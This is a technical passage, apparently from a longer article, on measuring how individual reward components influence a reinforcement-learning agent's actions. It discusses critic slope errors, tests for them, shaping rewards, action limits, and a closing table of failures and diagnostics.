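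That correlation comes from the contrast between tasks with few conflicts and tasks with many. Among the eight tasks with the fewest conflicts, the correlation is about −0.07 when recalculated from the published results. The average improvement was 4.6%, but most of it came from Digit and a running humanoid, and the other 11 tasks improved by 0.6% on average. The number of possible pairs also grows with the number of components, so a high conflict count may partly reflect a long reward function. Munn and colleagues don't normalise for this because they consider the extra conflicts a real part of the difficulty. They also tested variants of two further tasks with added objectives and found no significant correlation within either task.

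The count is useful for deciding whether to inspect a reward more closely, and GCR-PPO needs the gradients anyway. But a pair of gradients 91 degrees apart counts the same as a pair 180 degrees apart, regardless of their lengths. Resolving the conflicts made training up to 54% slower.

### Why a large update may not shift a particular action

For PPO, the length of $g_i$ is an unreliable measure of influence because it describes a change in the network's parameters, and the same change affects different states differently. Suppose a policy's average action is $\mu(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2x$, where $x$ describes the state. One component has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so both gradients have length 1. The second component shifts the action ten times as far as the first when $x=10$, but not at all when $x=0$.

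The gradient's length also depends on how the network stores the policy. Replacing $\theta_2$ with a parameter ten times as large, and dividing by ten inside the formula, leaves every action unchanged but makes that part of the gradient one tenth as long. Averaging the gradient over a batch can cancel a component's opposite effects in different states, as averaging action gradients can.

A designer can convert the gradient into shifts of particular actions. Let $J(s)$ be the matrix of slopes of the average action in state $s$ with respect to the parameters. A small update of size $\eta$ along $g_i$ moves that action by approximately

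$$\Delta\mu_i(s)\approx\eta\,J(s)\,g_i .$$

These shifts have the units of the action, keep their signs, and add up across the components. They describe a plain gradient step, but most optimisers rescale each parameter separately. They also show how a component would change the policy next, not how much it has contributed to the policy so far.

### One action distribution per component

Comparing distributions of actions avoids the dependence on the network's parameters. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, do this during training. For each objective, which corresponds to a reward component, they compute an improved version of the current policy:

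$$q_i(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_i(s,a)}{\eta_i}\Big).$$

Actions with high values for that objective become more likely. The temperature $\eta_i$ controls how much more likely, and the algorithm sets it so that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q_i$ and the current policy, averaged over states, stays within a limit $\varepsilon_i$. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The algorithm then trains a single new policy to match all the $q_i$ as closely as possible.

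The designer sets the limits $\varepsilon_i$ instead of reward weights. An objective with a limit of zero has no influence, and an objective with a higher limit than the others has more influence than they do. In a test with three actions and two objectives, Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum version switched to the best action for the first objective, even when its weights favoured the second. The version with separate limits kept its original choices because the first objective's temperature also became 20 times larger, which cancelled the change.

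The same happened when a simulated humanoid had to run while keeping its actions small. When the penalty for large actions grew tenfold, policies trained on the weighted sum no longer ran well, but those trained with separate limits still did.

A one-dimensional example shows what this robustness costs. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $Q_i$ is a straight line with slope $g_i$, the same in every state. Then $q_i$ is the same normal distribution shifted by $\sigma^2g_i/\eta_i$, and its KL divergence from the policy is $\sigma^2g_i^2/(2\eta_i^2)$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon_i$ gives a shift of

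$$\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon_i}$$

in the direction of the slope. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_i=0.01$, the action moves by 0.014 whether the slope is 1 or 1000. An objective with almost nothing at stake gets as much influence as one that decides whether the robot falls. If its Q-function is flat apart from errors in the critic, the temperature drops until those errors use up the whole allowance.

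The limits therefore can't serve as a measurement, because the designer chose them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't propose one, but their distributions can provide it if all the components share a single temperature $\eta$. The measure is then the KL divergence between the policy and

$$q_i(a|s)\propto\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_iQ_i(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

We can estimate the divergence in one state by drawing $M$ actions from the policy, computing $\exp(w_iQ_i/\eta)$ for each, and dividing each value by their sum to get shares $p_j$. The estimate is $\sum_j p_j\ln(Mp_j)$. It can't exceed $\ln M$, or about 6.9 for 1000 actions, so if several components come close to that value, the temperature is too low to tell them apart.

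In the straight-line example, the square root of the divergence is proportional to $\sigma|w_ig_i|$, the component's influence scaled by the policy's spread. This proportionality breaks down when the Q-function is curved. In the earlier example, the crash penalty applied only beyond 0.3, so it had no influence on a policy that steered at 0.1 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 16% of the sampled actions lie beyond 0.3, and a penalty severe enough to rule them out gives a divergence of $-\ln 0.84\approx0.17$. Because the components share a temperature, reward scale matters again, which is appropriate for an agent that trained on a weighted sum.

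An agent trained with separate limits has no fixed reward weights to put into the formula. The designer can use its temperatures instead, because $1/\eta_i$ determines how strongly each objective's slope moves the policy. The temperatures change during training, so the designer has to record them.

### What each measure requires and answers

| Measure | What it requires | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
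| Influence | Component Q-functions with reliable slopes | How steeply does this component's value change around the chosen action? |
| Removal effect | Component Q-functions that are reliable over a wide range of actions | How would this one action change without the component? |
| Policy with adjustable weights | One longer training run with many sets of weights | How does the same network act when the component's weight is zero? |
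| Retraining | Several training runs per component | What would a new agent learn without the component? |
| Contrastive difference | Component Q-functions and a named alternative | Which components favour this action over that one, and by how much? |
| Minimal sufficient explanation | Contrastive differences with a positive total | Which few components are enough to justify the choice? |
| Contrastive difference under disturbance | Component critics trained against an adversary | Which components favour this action when something interferes with it? |
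| Component advantage | One state-value function per component and recorded episodes | Did the action turn out better than the policy's average for this component? |
| Parameter gradient | Component advantages and access to the policy network | How would this component change the policy over a batch of states? |
| Divergence at a shared temperature | Component Q-functions and actions sampled from the policy | How much would this component change the distribution of actions? |

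## How the measurement goes wrong and how to detect it

### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Influence depends on the slopes of the component Q-functions, but ordinary critic training corrects only their values. Suppose the critic's Q-value for the Hopper's survival bonus has an error of $0.1\sin(100a)$, where $a$ is one of the torques. This error never exceeds 0.1, which is negligible when the Q-value is about 100. But its slope is $10\cos(100a)$, so the measured slope can be off by as much as 10. A critic that overestimates the value of every action by exactly 50 would still have the correct slopes.

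The training data can't rule out such ripples. In a continuous state space the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the critic has to infer the slope from what happened after other actions in similar states. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) points out that a function can fit any finite number of samples perfectly and still have arbitrarily different slopes at each of them.

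An early analysis of the problem comes from D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* For a deterministic policy, they proved that the error in the gradient used to train the policy is at most

$$\frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big\|\nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\Big\|,$$

with both slopes taken at the policy's action. Here $\hat Q$ is the critic, and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the policy's parameters can affect its actions. The bound contains the critic's slope error but not its value error.

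They then measured the slope error on Pendulum, a simple task with one motor. They fixed a randomly initialised policy, trained only its critic, and computed the true slopes by differentiating through the simulator. A critic trained in the usual way failed to predict the slopes at all, while one trained to match both values and slopes gradually learned them. The test used one task and an untrained policy, so it doesn't show how large the error is for a Hopper that runs well. But D'Oro and Jaśkowski note that ordinary algorithms learn reasonable policies despite such errors, so a high score doesn't show that an influence plot is accurate.

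Their remedy, MAGE, learns a model of the environment and uses it to compute how the critic's training error changes with the action. It then minimises both this slope and the error, because minimising the slope alone led to poor solutions. MAGE took roughly twice as long to train as a similar model-based method.

Later work extends this idea. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* trains the critic to match the whole distribution of slopes that a noisy environment produces. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches the critic's slopes to those of its training target, which requires a differentiable reward and simulator. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) instead penalises action gradients that change sharply between neighbouring states. This would probably make an influence plot smoother, but the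 slopes could still be wrong.

Another approach is to train the policy without using the critic's slopes. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) proposes an algorithm that draws several actions from the policy, gives more weight to those with higher Q-values, and makes the heavily weighted actions more likely. For such an agent, influence describes slopes that played no part in training. The divergence at a shared temperature is a better match because, like the algorithm, it compares the values of sampled actions.

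### Three tests of the slopes

If the simulator can return to a saved state, the designer can measure the slopes directly. Starting from the same state, one run begins with slightly more torque at one joint and another with slightly less, and both then follow the policy. With $G_i(a)$ for component $i$'s discounted return after a first action $a$, the slope in dimension $k$ is approximately

$$\frac{G_i(\bar a+h e_k)-G_i(\bar a-h e_k)}{2h},$$

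where $h$ is the size of the change and $e_k$ is a vector with 1 in dimension $k$ and 0 elsewhere. For the Hopper this takes three pairs of runs per state, and every run supplies the returns of all the components. SAC-D's critic predicts returns for a policy that samples its actions, so the runs should sample them too.

Sampling makes the returns noisy, and dividing by a small $h$ magnifies the noise. Suppose a component's return has a standard deviation of 5 and $h$ is 0.05. Estimating one slope with a standard error of 1 then takes about 5000 pairs of independent runs. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers and their returns have a correlation of 0.99, 50 pairs are enough. The correlation may be lower for walking robots, because a tiny change in torque can determine whether a foot touches the ground in time. Repeating the test with several values of $h$ shows whether the estimate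 is stable.

*Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks* (2021) describes a similar test, which fits a linear function to the returns after random changes of action and compares its slope with the critic's. Sanokowski and colleagues cite it as evidence that a critic's gradients can point in a poor direction. As a control, the paper also applies the linear fit to the critic's own outputs. For one of three network designs, the fitted slope agreed less well with the critic's exact derivative, probably because the Q-function was curved over the distance tested. Without this control, a designer could mistake curvature for an error in the critic.

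A careful reference may need a lot of data. For a comparison on the Hopper, *IADD-TR* (2026) used 256 states that the critics had not trained on, with 32 runs from each and up to 500 steps per run. It tested the gradients of a policy update that uses the critic's values, not action gradients, but the same design would work for both. *IADD-TR* measured agreement with the cosine, and warns that this checks only direction. A gradient that points the right way but is ten times too long still has a cosine of 1. Influence is a length, so a designer has to compare lengths as well.

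When the environment can't be reset to a saved state, as with a real robot, the designer can check whether critics trained from different random seeds agree. The critics should all use the same data and evaluate the same policy, because separately trained agents have different policies and therefore different true Q-functions. If the critics disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the critics may make the same mistake where data are missing.

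A third test adds a component that the actions cannot affect, so any slope in its Q-function must be an error. The simplest choice is a new random number at every step, drawn with a mean of zero, so that the true Q-value is zero for every action. A constant reward would not work, because actions can change how long the episode lasts.

The planted component needs a weight of zero in the policy update so that it doesn't change what the agent learns. To compute its influence, the designer uses a weight of 1 and scales its rewards to have a spread similar to a real component's. If the planted component then has an influence of 0.05 and head steadiness has 0.04, the influence of head steadiness can't be distinguished from noise. The test would also help interpret the Lunar Lander components that never gained much influence, since it shows how much influence noise alone can produce.

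### Masking the irrelevant dimensions

*SLAC*, the robot-learning method, prevents some wrong slopes by giving each Q-function only the action dimensions that affect its reward. The designer can specify these dimensions by hand, or the program can find them in data the robot collects by acting randomly before training.

For each reward term, a network learns to predict the reward from the state and the action, both with the full action and with one action dimension left out. If leaving out a dimension worsens the prediction by more than a set threshold, the Q-function keeps that dimension. Otherwise the program masks it.

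This test predicts only the reward during the current action, so it can miss delayed effects. For the Hopper's constant survival bonus, it would mask all three torques, even though one of them might make the robot fall. The risk is smaller in *SLAC* because each action lasts many time steps and the program adds up the rewards over that period.

With about 50 minutes of practice on a real robot, *SLAC* succeeded in 7 to 9 of 10 trials on each of four tasks. This doesn't show how much the mask contributed, because the closest comparison removed both the mask and the training objective that makes each action dimension control a separate thing, and the mask can't be used without that separation. The actions in these experiments were also discrete, so using such masks to measure the influence of continuous torques would need its own test. A simple test is to change a masked dimension in the simulator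 and see whether the component's return changes.

### Actions at their limits

Even a correct slope can be misleading at a limit such as full throttle, where the action has no room to move.

If $u$ is the policy network's output before tanh squashing, so that $a=\tanh(u)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial u}=(1-a^2)\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a}.$$

At $a=0.99$ the factor is $1-0.9801\approx0.02$, and at $a=0$ it is 1. In a single dimension, it is the same for all components and cancels in the shares. With several dimensions, it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the car's throttle is 0.99 and its steering is 0, progress has a slope of 10 in throttle only, and the crash penalty has a slope of 1 in steering only:

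| | Slope after squashing | Share | Slope before squashing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 91% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Crashes | 1 | 9% | 1 | 83% |

The influence metric uses the slope after squashing, which shows how much value depends on the throttle. The slope before squashing shows how strongly each component would change the network's output in the next update. Either is valid, but a report has to state which one it uses.

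To find out how far the action could move, the designer can take the two small steps in the definition of influence and clip the action each one reaches to the allowed range before subtracting. Suppose progress has a throttle slope of 10, comfort has −4, and the step size is 0.1. With both components, the step takes the throttle from 0.99 to 1.59, which is clipped to 1. Without progress, the throttle falls to 0.59, so the clipped influence of progress is 0.41. Without comfort, the throttle is still 1 after clipping, so the clipped influence of comfort is zero. Clipping therefore shows that progress outweighs comfort, which the ordinary metric can't do.

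It makes sense to count how often each action dimension is beyond, say, ±0.95, and to compute all three versions if this is common. If the composite gradient at such an action points back into the range, the policy may just be slow to correct itself, because squashing passes on little of that gradient.

### Shaping rewards that should have no influence

The shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, described earlier, has no influence if the episode never ends. If it ends after $T$ steps, the last score, or potential, remains:

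$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every final state is zero, the component's return is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Its Q-function is then $Q_i(s,a)=-\Phi(s)$ under every policy, so the gradient of $Q_i$ with respect to the action is zero.

Such a reward can nevertheless speed up learning. An untrained critic predicts roughly zero for the next state, so the component's training target is about $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which is higher for actions that lead to better states. The agent therefore gets useful guidance before it has ever earned the main reward. Once the critic has learned that the next state is worth $-\Phi(s')$, the target becomes

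$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')=-\Phi(s),$$

and the guidance disappears. The influence of a correctly built shaping reward should therefore start high and fade during training.

In Lunar Lander, the shares of the position, angle and velocity rewards stayed large throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues interpret this as possible overreliance on shaping. Whether the shares should have shrunk depends on how the environment computes these rewards, which they describe only in words, without formulas.

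One possible departure is to pay the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ without the discount factor. The sum then becomes

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)+\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T).$$

The middle term gives the agent a small reward at every step for being in a state with a high potential. Suppose the potential is −100 until the craft reaches the pad and 0 from then on. With $\gamma=0.99$, the plain difference adds $100\times0.99^{50}\approx61$ to the discounted return if the craft arrives after 50 steps, and about 37 if it arrives after 100, so the agent gains by arriving sooner. With the discount factor included, the total is exactly 100 in both cases, because the agent also receives 1 for every step it waits.

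Shaping can also change the agent's incentives when the final state's potential isn't zero. If an episode ends in a crash where the potential is −80, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is about −48 after 50 steps and −29 after 100, so the agent loses less by crashing later. A similar term remains if the environment replaces the last shaping reward with a crash penalty.

If Lunar Lander's rewards depart from the exact form in one of these ways, their lasting influence is real. The agent gets more reward for a quick and steady approach, so it isn't relying on them too much. A designer who dislikes that behaviour should change the reward. If the rewards have the exact form, the lasting influence must come from errors in the critic. Slope errors are a less likely explanation because the results agree with the contrastive differences of Juozapaitis and colleagues, which don't use slopes, but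 errors in the values could affect both methods.

A direct test needs only recorded episodes and the formula for $\Phi$. For each episode that reached a terminal state, the designer adds $\Phi(s_0)$ to the discounted sum of the shaping rewards. If the shaping has the exact form, the result is zero for every episode, whatever the agent did.

An exact shaping reward is also a better planted component than random numbers. Its Q-function varies from state to state, which makes it hard for the critic to learn, but its true slope is zero everywhere.

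### Distant cliffs and second peaks

In an earlier example, a crash penalty that applied only beyond a steering value of 0.3 had no influence on a car that steered at 0.1. Suppose the penalty's Q-value drops abruptly from 0 to −10 at 0.3.

Averaging the slope over sampled actions doesn't help if the drop is a perfect step, because the slope is zero on both sides. Averaging the values does. For Gaussian noise $w$ with standard deviation 1 and a smoothing distance $\sigma$, the slope of the smoothed Q-function is

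$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\frac{Q_i(s,\bar a+\sigma w)-Q_i(s,\bar a)}{\sigma}\,w\Big].$$

Subtracting $Q_i(s,\bar a)$ doesn't change the average but makes the estimate less noisy. In the example, the smoothed slope is −0.03 for $\sigma=0.05$, −5.4 for $\sigma=0.1$ and −12.1 for $\sigma=0.2$. The slope depends heavily on $\sigma$, so the designer has to choose a value that is meaningful for the machine, such as the spread of the policy's actions or the precision of the steering.

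*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) proposes building the same kind of smoothing into the critic's training targets. This gives a different Q-function from smoothing a finished critic. For measurement, smoothing the finished critic is simpler because it leaves the policy unchanged.

The measured slope can be nonzero even where the true Q-function is flat. Na and Lee trained the actor-critic algorithm DDPG on a task with one state and one action dimension from −1 to 1, in which the agent earned a reward only in a narrow interval around 0.5. The true Q-function is flat everywhere else, but the learned one had irregular bumps and slopes across the range. In an influence plot for that critic, a component would appear to shape the action where it has no effect.

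A second peak can make the signed vector point away from a component's best action. Suppose the component's Q-function has a low peak of 5 at a steering value of 0.2 and a high peak of 20 at −0.8. At a steering value of 0.1, the slope points right, towards the low peak, although the best action is far to the left. Smoothing over a distance of 0.1 or 0.2 doesn't reveal this, because the high peak is too far away.

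To look for both problems, the designer can vary one action dimension at a time and record each component's range (its highest value minus its lowest) alongside its slope. In the crash example, a slope of 0 with a range of 10 shows that the component changes further from the policy's action. Varying one dimension at a time can miss a peak that requires steering and throttle to change together, so it's worth searching the whole action space for a few important states, as when measuring the removal effect. Before concluding that a peak or cliff exists far from the policy's actions, the designer should start some simulator runs with an action from that region.

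### Rewards that are not sums

When a single reward component is a product, such as speed times posture, its measured influence is valid but reflects only the two factors' combined effect on the action.

A designer can still compare two actions by running the simulator once with each and recording both factors. If speed and posture are $f$ and $g$ in one run and $f'$ and $g'$ at the same step in the other, the difference in reward splits exactly:

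$$f'g'-fg=\frac{g+g'}{2}(f'-f)+\frac{f+f'}{2}(g'-g).$$

Suppose the second action raises the speed from 2 to 3 but lowers the posture score from 0.9 to 0.5, so the reward falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Speed accounts for +0.7 of the change and posture for −1.0. Summing these parts over the steps, with the usual discounts, splits the difference between the two returns into a speed part and a posture part. If the runs have different lengths, the missing steps count as zero reward, and the designer has to decide how to divide the loss from ending early between speed and posture. If the runs are random, the designer also has to average the parts over many pairs of runs.

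A reward that is the minimum of several scores can be written as a sum by giving each component its score when that score is the lowest and zero otherwise. The component Q-functions then add up correctly, but their slopes can be misleading. If a small change of action makes balance the lowest score instead of speed, with both scores at about 0.6, the speed component drops from 0.6 to 0 and the balance component rises from 0 to 0.6, although the reward hardly changes. Both components would then appear to have a large influence. Keeping the minimum as one component and reporting how often each score is the lowest is more informative.

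Retraining works for any reward. The designer can replace one factor of a product with a constant close to its usual value, or leave one score out of a minimum, and compare the new agent's actions with the old one's. A Q-function for speed alone would correctly predict the agent's future speed, but it would not be a share of the total Q-value.

### The published limitations

MacGlashan and colleagues list three limitations of their method besides the restriction to a single learned policy. It needs a reward with several components, and they studied only linear combinations of those components. It also works best with algorithms that learn Q-functions, and influence can't be computed without a Q-function.

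The last restriction matters less than it did in 2022. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) presents REPPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, as PPO does, but trains a Q-function and uses its slopes to improve the policy. Giving that Q-function one output per component would make it possible to measure influence in such agents, although the slopes would need the same tests.

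The list doesn't include wrong slopes, action limits or flat regions. MacGlashan and colleagues do warn that value estimates are not ground truth and can lead to incorrect conclusions when people base real decisions on them.

### Failures, symptoms and tests

The table also includes failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong slopes in the critic | Influence jumps between almost identical states, or critics disagree | Measure slopes in a resettable simulator, retrain critics with new seeds, or plant a component that actions can't affect |
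| Rare final steps, as in Ant | One component's critic loss is very large | Plot each component's loss and train on a version without early endings |
| A mask that hides a delayed effect | Influence is exactly zero in one action dimension in every state | Change that dimension in the simulator and record the component's return |
| Actions at their limits | A steep slope points out of the allowed range | Compare slopes before and after squashing, and clip the small steps |
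| Inexact shaping reward | Its influence doesn't fade during training | Add the starting potential to the discounted shaping return and check for zero |
| Distant cliff | Influence is near zero, but the component's value varies widely over the action range | Smooth the values over a chosen distance and start simulator runs beyond the cliff |
| Second peak | The removal effect is large although influence is small, or the signed vector points away from the component's best action | Search the whole action range from several starting points |
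| Product or minimum split into separate terms | The recorded components don't add up to the reward, or their values jump in opposite directions | Compare the sum with the total reward, then treat the product or minimum as one component |
| Cancellation at a maximum | The largest share stays near 50% | Compute the removal effect |
| Arbitrary action units | Shares change when an action dimension is rescaled | Recompute them with a reference amount for each dimension |
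| Arbitrary division of the reward | Two components have nearly opposite gradients in almost every state | Add their vectors and recompute the shares |
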